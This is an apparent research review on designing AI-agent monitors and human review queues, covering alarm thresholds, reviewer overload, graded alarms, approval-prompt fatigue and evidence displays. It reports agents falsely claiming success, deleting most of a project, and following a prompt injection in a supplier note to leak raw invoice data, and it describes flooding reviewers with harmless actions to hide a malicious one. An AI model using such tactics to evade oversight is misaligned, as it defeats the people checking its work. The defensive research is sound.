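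A budget limits the share of flags that can be real. In the example, the top 1% is 100 sessions, and only 20 real problems exist. Even a perfect monitor would produce 80 false flags, and a budget of 10% would produce at least 980. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), flagging the top 10% of agent records caught 72% of the cases in which an agent wrongly reported success, and half the flags were real. These figures imply a base rate of about 7%. At a base rate of 0.2%, at most 2% of flags could be real under the same budget.

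The table below shows what happens under a fixed threshold and under a fixed budget when activity changes. It assumes that the ranking within each level is no better than random, which is slightly pessimistic.

| | Strict threshold | Top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | 62 flags, 12 real (19%) | 100 flags, 12 or 13 real |
| Real problems rise from 20 to 200 | 169 flags, 120 real (71%) | 100 flags, about 71 real |
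| Harmless sessions pass the strict threshold four times as often | 212 flags, 12 real (6%) | 100 flags, about 6 real |

Neither method keeps the meaning of a flag constant. With a fixed threshold, a change in activity shows up immediately as extra flags, although the operator can't tell from the count alone whether they are real. With a budget, the queue stays the same length every day, so the operator will notice the change only by tracking how many flags reviewers confirm. In the last row, the number of real problems that reach a reviewer drops by half while the workload stays the same, perhaps because staff have started using a new tool to which the monitor gives high suspicion scores.

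A budget of 1% of sessions also differs from a fixed budget of 100 sessions when activity changes. If activity doubles with the same mix, the 1% budget grows from 100 to 200 sessions, and the same share of flags will be real. Keeping the limit at 100 makes the effective threshold stricter, so a larger share of flags will be real but more of the problems will go unread.

Tied scores can make a limit on false alarms impossible to meet. In one design that Pramod and colleagues tested, about a quarter of harmless sessions got the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep false alarms to 10%.

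An operator can combine the two methods by assigning labels with fixed thresholds and having reviewers read from the top of the queue until they run out of time. The operator can then use the number of unread flagged sessions as a warning that activity has changed or that the team is too small.

### Disagreement and overload among reviewers

The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees which 20 sessions are real problems. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) argues that real-world signals are often a matter of degree. Under US rules, two aircraft are in conflict when they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, but a controller with many climbing and descending planes may act when two are 8 miles apart. An agent that slightly exceeded its permission is a similar borderline case. If a stricter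 reviewer counted ten of the 50 false "high" flags as real, the share of "high" flags that are real would rise from 19% to 35% without any change in the monitor.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure such disagreement on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model then labelled the same actions as three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less than one model playing three roles.

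Turan also modelled a reviewer who gets worse as the workload grows. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous action at the 50th review. The simulation sent different shares of the 125 actions to this reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the monitor allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

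| Capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is reviewed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation with no human subjects. Turan assumed the decline in reliability instead of measuring it, and some version of the result follows from that assumption. The percentages also depend on a weak monitor and an unusually difficult set of actions, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many flags a real person can handle.

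The model can still illustrate how overload could affect the choice of threshold. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 100 handles the 10,000-session example, and reliability falls in the way Turan assumes. Under the strict threshold, the reviewer reads 62 flags carefully and catches all 12 real problems among them. Under the loose threshold, with 517 flags in random order, the reviewer catches only about 7 of the 18 real problems. If the reviewer reads the "high" flags before the "medium" ones, the total rises to about 14. Under these assumptions, sorting the queue matters more than choosing between the thresholds. The model leaves out the risk that people will respond less to every alarm when most alarms are false.

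An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who could check 25 actions. When the monitor sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. At a less sensitive setting, which sent 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that number, this setting also overloaded the reviewer, and by about 250 the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time at either setting.

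## How people respond to two-state and graded alarms

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer misses problems only when the queue gets too long. Real people also start ignoring alarms when most of them are false, even if they have time to respond. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it mainly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where a person does one task while an automatic alarm monitors another. Some of their experiments compared two-state alarms, which either sound or stay silent, with graded alarms, which show how likely a real problem is.

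### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to every alarm or to none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy if real and false alarms look the same. Suppose 30% of alarms are real and someone answers a random 30% of all alarms. That person will make the right decision on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of alarms, while someone who ignores every alarm will be right on 70%. But ignoring every alarm also misses every real problem, so if a missed problem does enough harm, it is best to answer every alarm. However much harm each kind of error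 does, answering some alarms at random is never better than the better of answering all or none.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, examined individual strategies more closely. Students in Berlin ran a simulated chemical plant, where they used some mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of about six containers a minute. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were real.

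In the first of four experiments, 56 students had five seconds to decide whether to rework a container, which they could not inspect. They practised with feedback and then learned the alarm's exact record. By the second half, students whose alarms were real 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were real 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all.

These averages look like probability matching, but the individual results were more varied. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real at most half the time, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. A review team's average response rate could look moderate even if half the team had stopped responding to the monitor, so it helps to track each reviewer's rate.

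Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in this experiment, because the students lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, and ignoring alarms left them more time to order supplies. It would be dangerous where a missed problem is much worse than a wasted check.

### What people do when the alarm is silent

Researchers use "compliance" to mean responding when an alarm sounds and "reliance" to mean taking no action when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed problems should mainly reduce reliance.

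The first Berlin experiment fits this distinction. It used a green light instead of silence to indicate that there was no alarm. In three of the groups, the green light was right 86% to 98% of the time and every student relied on it, although 50% to 90% of their alarms were false. In the group where the green light was right only 41% of the time, two of ten students treated nearly every green light as an alarm. However, Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which false alarms weakened reliance, so the distinction may not be absolute.

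Reviewers of AI activity have even more reason to assume that no alarm means no problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 9,481 of the 9,483 sessions below the loose threshold were harmless. Reviewers would rarely open one of these without being told to, so the two missed problems will probably go unnoticed unless the operator schedules random checks.

### What changes when people can check

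Most reviewers can read the transcript before they decide, but the students in the first experiment had nothing to inspect. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students a button that opened an image of the container. The image always settled the question, but checking it took about eight seconds, during which the students could not order supplies.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, students checked most alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more. This group made the right decision on 98% of its alarms. The group with 70% real alarms made the right decision on 82%, partly because its members accepted more alarms without checking. But checking took time away from the other job. Students whose alarms were real at most half the time placed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

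The third experiment raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. The fourth experiment added a third task, and this heavier workload reduced checking more. Students whose alarms were real 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarms were real 70% of the time now accepted most of them without checking.

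The students were still more careful about missing a fault than about reworking a good container. When 90% of alarms were real, many accepted the 10% risk of a needless repair, but when only 10% were real, few accepted the same risk of missing a fault, even though both mistakes carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that acting on an alarm may feel safer than ignoring it. This could make reviewers too quick to block an agent when they have no time to read the transcript.

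### The graded alarm

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the graded alarm in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). They reasoned that a busy operator could put off a weak alarm but respond to a strong one immediately. A two-state alarm gives the same signal in both cases, so the operator has to stop work to tell them apart.

*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes a test of the idea in which participants did an easy or difficult tracking task while an automated monitor helped them with a second task, deciding whether a signal was present. The graded version of the monitor had four states: white for no signal, green for "possible signal", yellow for "likely signal" and magenta for "urgent signal". The monitor presented its result either visually or in speech.

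When the tracking task was difficult, people did better on the signal task with the graded alarm than with a two-state one. Their tracking was no better or worse. Whether the alarm used colours or speech made no difference. Only four people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence that graded alarms work, though it suggests the idea was worth testing.

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) tested it on 30 students under conditions closer to those of AI monitoring. Problems were rare, most alarms were false, and responding to an alarm meant looking into it. The students flew a simple simulated mission on one screen while engine alarms appeared on another. They could press a key to see the oil temperature and pressure, then decide whether the engine needed a reset. They lost three points for ignoring a real alarm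 and one point for looking into a false one.

In each half-hour session, 18 alarms were real and 82 were false. The graded version split the same 100 alarms into 16 marked "danger", of which 14 were real, and 84 marked "warning", of which 4 were real. Every student used both versions and knew these proportions.

| | Two-state alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real alarms looked into | 56% | 80% |
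| False alarms looked into | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms looked into | 54% | 37% |

With the two-state alarm, students looked into real and false alarms about equally often because they had no way to tell them apart. They opened about 54 alarms per session to find 10 real problems. With the graded alarm, they opened about 37 and found 14. The improvement in finding real problems was greater when the workload was high.

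This is the strongest result in favour of grading, but 4 of the 18 real problems had the weaker label. A student who opened only "danger" alarms would have missed all four. If a monitor gives its weakest label to some of the most severe problems, missing a small share of problems could still cause most of the harm.

### Three states in the chemical plant

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in the same simulated plant. The two-state alarm flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of these flags were correct. The three-state alarm flagged the same number but split them into 16 red alarms, 88% of them correct, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them correct.

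When people could not inspect the containers, they answered about 70% of the two-state alarms. With the graded version, they answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, or 47% of all flags. The cry-wolf effect persisted but shifted to the yellow warnings. Ignoring a flag was more often correct there, so people made fewer wrong decisions.

Half of the 60 participants could open a picture of the container, which showed 16 green marks if it was faulty and 15 if it was not. Of these, participants with the two-state alarm checked 92% of their flags. Those with the graded alarm also checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and they accepted the other 63% without checking. The two groups made equally few wrong decisions, but people with the graded alarm got more done on the ordering task.

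Graded alarms improved people's decisions when they had to guess and saved them time when they could check. Saving time carried some risk, because about one in eight red alarms was false.

### Do people use extra levels?

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether three levels of alert are better than two, using 44 students who could not inspect the containers. One group had a four-state alarm, which split the yellow warnings of the three-state version into amber and yellow. The table shows how often each group responded to its flags.

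| Alarm | Flag | Number of flags | Share that were real | Answered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-state | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-state | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-state | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alarm states than with two, and fewer still with four. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The groups did not differ detectably in the number of faults they missed, and missed faults are usually the more serious mistake.

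Students with the four-state alarm answered most amber flags but almost none of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people had reduced the four states to two, treating yellow like green and amber like red. If so, a two-state alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages*. They divided 60 students among the same three alarms and a strict two-state alarm, which sounded only for containers that the four-state version would have marked amber or red. About 69% of the containers the strict alarm flagged were faulty. It missed six or seven of the 30 faulty containers in each 100, while the other alarms missed only about one.

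The strict alarm nevertheless led to the fewest missed faults once people's decisions were included. Students using the loose two-state alarm ignored many flags and missed the faults behind them, while those using the strict one responded to every flag. Everyone using the strict alarm did whatever it indicated, so they all had exactly the same numbers of missed faults and needless repairs, and software could have carried out the repairs just as well.

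The strict alarm also gave the best overall separation of faulty from good containers. The four-state alarm did better than the loose two-state alarm on this measure, but the three-state alarm did not differ significantly from either.

Most people simplified the four-state alarm. Ten of its 14 users ignored nearly all yellow flags, and half answered nearly all amber flags as if they were red. Most of the others answered some amber flags and not others, so not everyone reduced the alarm to two states. In *The more the better*, an experiment with 48 people, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found that four or five states led to more correct decisions than three, but five were no better than four. A fourth state may therefore help, but there is little reason to add a fifth.

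The strict alarm's success is harder to reproduce in AI monitoring. It worked because most of its flags were real, which was possible because 30% of the containers were faulty. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.2%, only 19% of flags above the strict threshold were real. If the threshold were raised until most flags were real, the monitor would miss many more problems, and reviewers' greater trust in the flags might not make up for that.

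### Where graded alarms did not help

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that student pilots got no general benefit from a graded alarm. They kept a cursor on target with a joystick while a small display showed other aircraft, a new one every ten seconds. They had to click on any aircraft that would come within three miles. A two-state alarm turned the border of the display red or said "conflict conflict". The three-state version also had an amber border, or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles.

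Two experiments, each with 12 pilots, used different thresholds. With the higher threshold, the two-state alarm made 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts out of 80 aircraft. With the lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

Under the higher threshold, the pilots detected conflicts equally well with both types of alarm but tracked about 7% less accurately with the graded one. Under the lower threshold, the graded alarm made them worse at detecting conflicts when the tracking was difficult. Sorkin and colleagues found the opposite, that their graded alarm helped most under a heavy workload.

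Despite the extra false alarms, the lower threshold itself helped pilots detect conflicts much more accurately and track better, probably because they spent less effort looking for conflicts that the alarm had missed. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection, and the comparison is between two different groups of pilots. About 70% of the alarms in their study were still real, so they warn against setting the threshold much lower.

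Colcombe's dissertation includes these two experiments and two more, in which pilots did mental arithmetic instead of tracking. When they read the numbers on a screen, they took 8.4 seconds to respond to a conflict with the graded alarm and 7.1 seconds with the two-state one. The graded alarm did not protect their performance on the arithmetic either. Its middle level seems to have caused much of the delay, since pilots took 11.8 seconds to respond to it and 7.3 to the top level.

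The dissertation's abstract states that more false alarms made pilots worse at their other task, and that graded alarms did not reduce this effect. However, the detailed results in both the dissertation and the published article show that pilots tracked better with the system prone to false alarms. The finding that graded alarms gave no protection is better supported than the claim that false alarms worsened performance.

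### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the top level was much better than the two-state alarm it replaced. The table below uses the numbers of real and false alarms in each design.

| Experiment | Two-state alarm: share real | Top level: share real | Level below: share real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engine alarm | 18% | 88% | 5% |
| Chemical plant, three states | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Aircraft, higher threshold | 78% | 81% | 48% |
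| Aircraft, lower threshold | 72% | 71% | 50% |

A red or "danger" signal was far more reliable than the ordinary alarm in the engine and chemical-plant experiments, but only about as reliable in the aircraft experiments, so pilots who saw red learned almost nothing extra. The amber level marked cases that were hard to judge, and pilots may have needed time to deal with them. With the higher threshold, the graded alarm also sounded 58 times for every 80 aircraft, compared with 46 for the two-state alarm.

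The pilots could also see the aircraft throughout, so the alarm was never their only source of information. In the chemical plant, grading improved decisions only when people could not inspect the containers. In the engine experiment, students could also check the readings, but they had to leave their main screen to do so. Grading helped them decide when that was worthwhile.

*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found that a graded alarm had no advantage over a two-state one when checking was more burdensome. One might have expected graded alarms to help most when checking is possible but burdensome. A heavy workload increased the benefit of graded alarms in the engine experiment but revealed disadvantages in the aircraft experiments, so the effect of workload is also unsettled.

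### From control rooms to review queues

Someone reviewing AI activity usually has minutes per case instead of seconds, and can read the transcript before deciding. This situation is most like the Berlin experiments in which people could check whether an alarm was correct. In those experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared under a moderate workload. A team with enough time might therefore keep reading flags carefully even if nine out of ten are false.

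However, the rest of the queue can act as the second task, because time spent on one flag leaves less for the others. A long queue could lead reviewers to behave like the students in the fourth Berlin experiment, who ignored weak alarms and accepted strong ones. The experiments also don't cover flags as unreliable as the "medium" level in the earlier example, of which only 1.3% were real. The lowest share for any alarm or level in the experiments was about 5%, for the engine warnings.

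Reviewers also can't check as conclusively. The image of a container always showed the right answer, but a transcript may not show whether the agent had permission. The students knew exactly how reliable their alarms were, and most had just practised with immediate feedback. Reviewers may have only a rough idea of how reliable a monitor has been, especially if nobody tells them what happened after they passed a case on.

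Despite these differences, an operator can use the experiments to choose levels. Before adding a "high" level, the operator should check past reviews to see whether flags at that level would be right much more often than the average flag. A "high" level that is right 20% of the time helps if the average flag is right 3% of the time, but not if the average is 19%.

Adding flags to the queue at a level reviewers would ignore is also of little use. Students answered only one of 34 yellow flags on the four-state alarm, although about six of the 34 were real. Unless the suspected behaviour is severe, the weakest flags could go to a second automated check, or reviewers could read a fixed random sample of them, instead of each reviewer deciding which yellow flags deserve attention.

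### Approval prompts for coding agents

There is some evidence that people also tire of warnings about AI agents. Many coding agents ask the user for approval before they change a file or run a command. These prompts work much like an alarm with a very low threshold, because they interrupt the user even though the action is usually harmless. Unlike a student who ignored an alarm and did nothing, a user who stops reading the prompts clicks "yes" or turns them off, which lets the agent go ahead.

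In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports cover confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned off the prompts by enabling "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues say users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

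In 31 reports, the prompts did not give users the information they needed. A prompt may show only the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code hidden in that file. Reading such a prompt carefully does not help much, so the user loses little at the time by approving it without thought. The Berlin students kept checking unreliable alarms when a check gave them a clear answer, but many of these prompts offer no comparable check.

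Protection that interferes with work can have the same result as too many prompts. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports cover cases where something went wrong rather than a sample of users, so we can't use them to estimate what share of people turn prompts off or how much this raises the risk. Some users may also have turned prompts off to work faster, not because they were tired of them. Still, the reports show that switching off approval can lead to harm. Zhong and colleagues' explanation also fits what happened in the alarm experiments when most alarms were false and people were busy.

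They propose asking users less often instead of grading the prompts. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them together. It interrupts the agent mainly for access that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer requests to the user. People may take the remaining requests more seriously, as the Berlin students did with the strict alarm, but the drop in requests does not by itself show that they will.

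## What to show beside the score: verdicts, reasons or evidence

A reviewer who sees only a suspicion score of 0.7 has little to check, like a user who sees only `python3 setup.py` in an approval prompt. A monitor's report can also include a verdict ("the agent had no permission"), the reasons for it, or the transcript passages it is based on. The choice matters most when the monitor is wrong, because its verdict is then false and its reasons support a false conclusion, but a passage copied from the transcript still accurately records what the agent did.

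### A fact-checking experiment with ten conditions

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared these kinds of help for people checking an AI system's work. Participants judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each one, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct.

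The help came from an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority, which ranged from 50% to 100% and was fairly well calibrated.

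The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and people working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly.

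These 280 sentences are a little like a monitoring queue, because software has dealt with the clear cases and people get those on which its verdict is often wrong. To find out what kind of help works there, Jain and colleagues recruited new groups of paid online participants, about 72 in each of ten conditions. Nobody took part in more than one condition, and everyone could search the web. One group worked without help. The others saw some of the following parts of the AI fact-checker's output:

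- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the quotes the AI had selected (always shown with the search results)
- reasoning about each claim
- the verdict
- confidence, as a word and a number together, such as "low (65%)"

Eight groups saw different combinations of these parts. A ninth group saw a "debate" of two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

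On the 280 sentences, only the display with search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, detectably improved accuracy. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. The paper reports two figures for people without help, 69.3% beside a chart and 67.3% in its statistical appendix, and the lower one fits its detailed results better. Search results alone (68.7%) and the debate (64.9%) made no detectable difference.

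The advantage of evidence is not certain. If evidence had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline, so even if none had an effect, the chance of at least one such result was closer to 19%, assuming the comparisons were independent. People who saw the evidence also did detectably better than those who saw the debate or a verdict with confidence, but not detectably better than those who saw the evidence with reasoning or a verdict. The cases where the AI was wrong provide a stronger argument for showing evidence alone.

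### Over-reliance

Jain and colleagues tested for over-reliance by comparing people with and without help on the sentences the AI had misjudged. If people did worse with help, they had relied on it too much.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

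The 45% was calculated from the last display's overall accuracy, 69.8%. Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The fuller display helped more when the AI was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong.

The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. The fuller display therefore gained about 9 points of overall accuracy (0.605 × 15) from the sentences the AI got right and lost about 6 points (0.395 × 16) on those it got wrong, for a net gain of at most about 3 points. Evidence alone gained about 5 points on the sentences the AI got right and lost nothing on the others.

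If these accuracies stayed the same, the fuller display would beat evidence alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. In the earlier monitoring example, only 19% of "high" flags were real. Reviewers would probably learn to distrust a monitor that was wrong so often, so the calculation can't predict their accuracy, but it suggests that showing a verdict is most dangerous when most flags are false.

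When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did detectably worse than unassisted people, even though its confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, not much better than a coin toss. People who saw the full output, with or without confidence, also did detectably worse. Those who saw only a verdict did not. The experiment can't show whether a word such as "low" or a number such as "65%" would have worked better alone, because the two always appeared together.

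People may also misunderstand what such a figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence figures. Some read the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of it that was correct or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. Showing how often past flags with the same score were real would avoid some of this confusion.

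People in the DeepMind experiment relied too much on the AI even though the instructions warned that it could make mistakes and the display repeated that its output might be misleading. Offering a bonus did not prevent this either. In a follow-up, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. People working without help did better with the bonus on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% correct, compared with 61.4% without it). But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than those who had no help.

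People may read less of the evidence when somebody has already explained it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants an AI verdict on a factual claim and a percentage showing how certain the AI was. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen, then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. They named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, sure or unsure, but used them less often when the screen also contained a written explanation. Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

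Evidence also has to be easy to reach. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. A link to a 300-step transcript may therefore be of little use to reviewers, whereas they can read a few lines quoted in the report with almost no effort.

A quote can still mislead by omission. In the case of the agent that took a bot's token, a monitor could quote the command that extracted the token and leave out an earlier message giving permission. The quote would then look like convincing evidence of an attack. Reviewers therefore need the lines around the quote and a quick way to search the rest of the session.

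### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with people from the same pool, who had become better at the task. Without help, they were now right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences. Seeing evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the full output without its confidence made none either. People who saw the full output with its confidence were right on only 70.0%, detectably worse than people with no help.

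By then, unassisted people were beating the AI by almost 14 percentage points on these sentences, so its advice could help them less and harm their accuracy more. If an operator tests a display on new reviewers, the result may no longer hold six months later. Repeating the test as reviewers gain experience, with a group that gets no verdict or score, would be a sensible precaution.

Experienced reviewers of AI activity may still need evidence, because their task can be harder to do without it. The fact-checkers had one sentence to assess and could find sources with an ordinary web search. A reviewer may have to find three relevant commands in a session with hundreds of steps, where a pointer to them saves much more work. The experiment also measured accuracy with generous time limits, and a display that makes no difference to accuracy can still be worthwhile if it saves time. In the fact-checking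 experiment, however, every kind of help made people slower, and those shown only search results took longest, perhaps because they read them carefully.

### Organising the evidence around a consequence

An agent's harmful action may look innocent unless the reviewer connects it to several earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Later, the agent asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so the request shows no sign of a problem.

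The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 such requests each, making 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The exact-action display added the details of the command, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order.
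- The consequence display contained the same facts as the full log but organised them around the effect of the action.

In the invoice case, the consequence display quoted the user's instruction at the top, next to the file's history and the details of the pending transfer. A statement above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The display highlighted the relevant steps in the log, which the volunteer could click to open. It gave no verdict, so the volunteer still had to compare the effect of approval with the instruction.

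| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the bare prompt, but people took more than twice as long to decide. Organising the same facts around a consequence reduced unsafe approvals from 39 to 29 out of 120 and saved about five seconds per decision.

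That last reduction might be due to chance. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between volunteers and scenarios, they estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval is so wide partly because only 20 people used each display. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. A single statement may be too short to explain a long chain of files.

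The consequence display reduced unsafe approvals but slightly increased refusals of harmless work. When unsafe requests are rare, there are more of these extra refusals for each unsafe approval prevented. Suppose two of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study. With the bare prompt, they would approve about one unsafe request and refuse 83 harmless ones. With the consequence display, they would approve about half an unsafe request on average and refuse 141 harmless ones. In practice, these rates would probably change, because people who hardly ever see an unsafe request may start approving nearly everything.

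The study also assumed that the stated consequence was correct. If the software that produced it confused two files, a clear, confident sentence could persuade a reviewer to block harmless work or approve a leak. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing people with wrong and incomplete statements next. The links to the log can help reviewers catch such mistakes, but only if reviewers open them.

### A separate answer for missing evidence

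The software behind the consequence display records which files went into which other files. Before an important action, it compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record is too incomplete to judge the action. The volunteers did not see these verdicts, because the researchers wanted both evidence-rich displays to contain the same facts.

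A suspicion score doesn't show why a monitor is unsure. A monitor may return 0.5 because the agent's instructions are ambiguous, or because the log of the agent's last 40 commands is missing. The reviewer needs to judge the instructions in the first case and look for the log in the second.

In a test without human reviewers, the software examined 120 actions that broke the user's instructions. It correctly flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also examined 120 harmless actions, wrongly flagging 5 and returning "unknown" for 2. An operator can block the unknown cases automatically, but agents then complete fewer harmless tasks if records are often incomplete. With part of the record missing, one agent completed 76.7% of its harmless tasks under this rule, compared with 83.3% when the record was complete.

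Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what is missing. A report could read "Unknown: no record of where this file came from" and include a button to request the record. A middling score might lead the reviewer to guess instead.

### Displays that changed confidence or checking but not accuracy

Marking missing evidence does not guarantee better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that marked each requirement of a task as met, unknown or contradicted. They developed it over three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser and people can check its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

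The first study showed how easily people miss mistakes in a long record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

In the second study, participants read different summaries of finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of requirements and assumptions, they recognized 65%, but took longer. The questions differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

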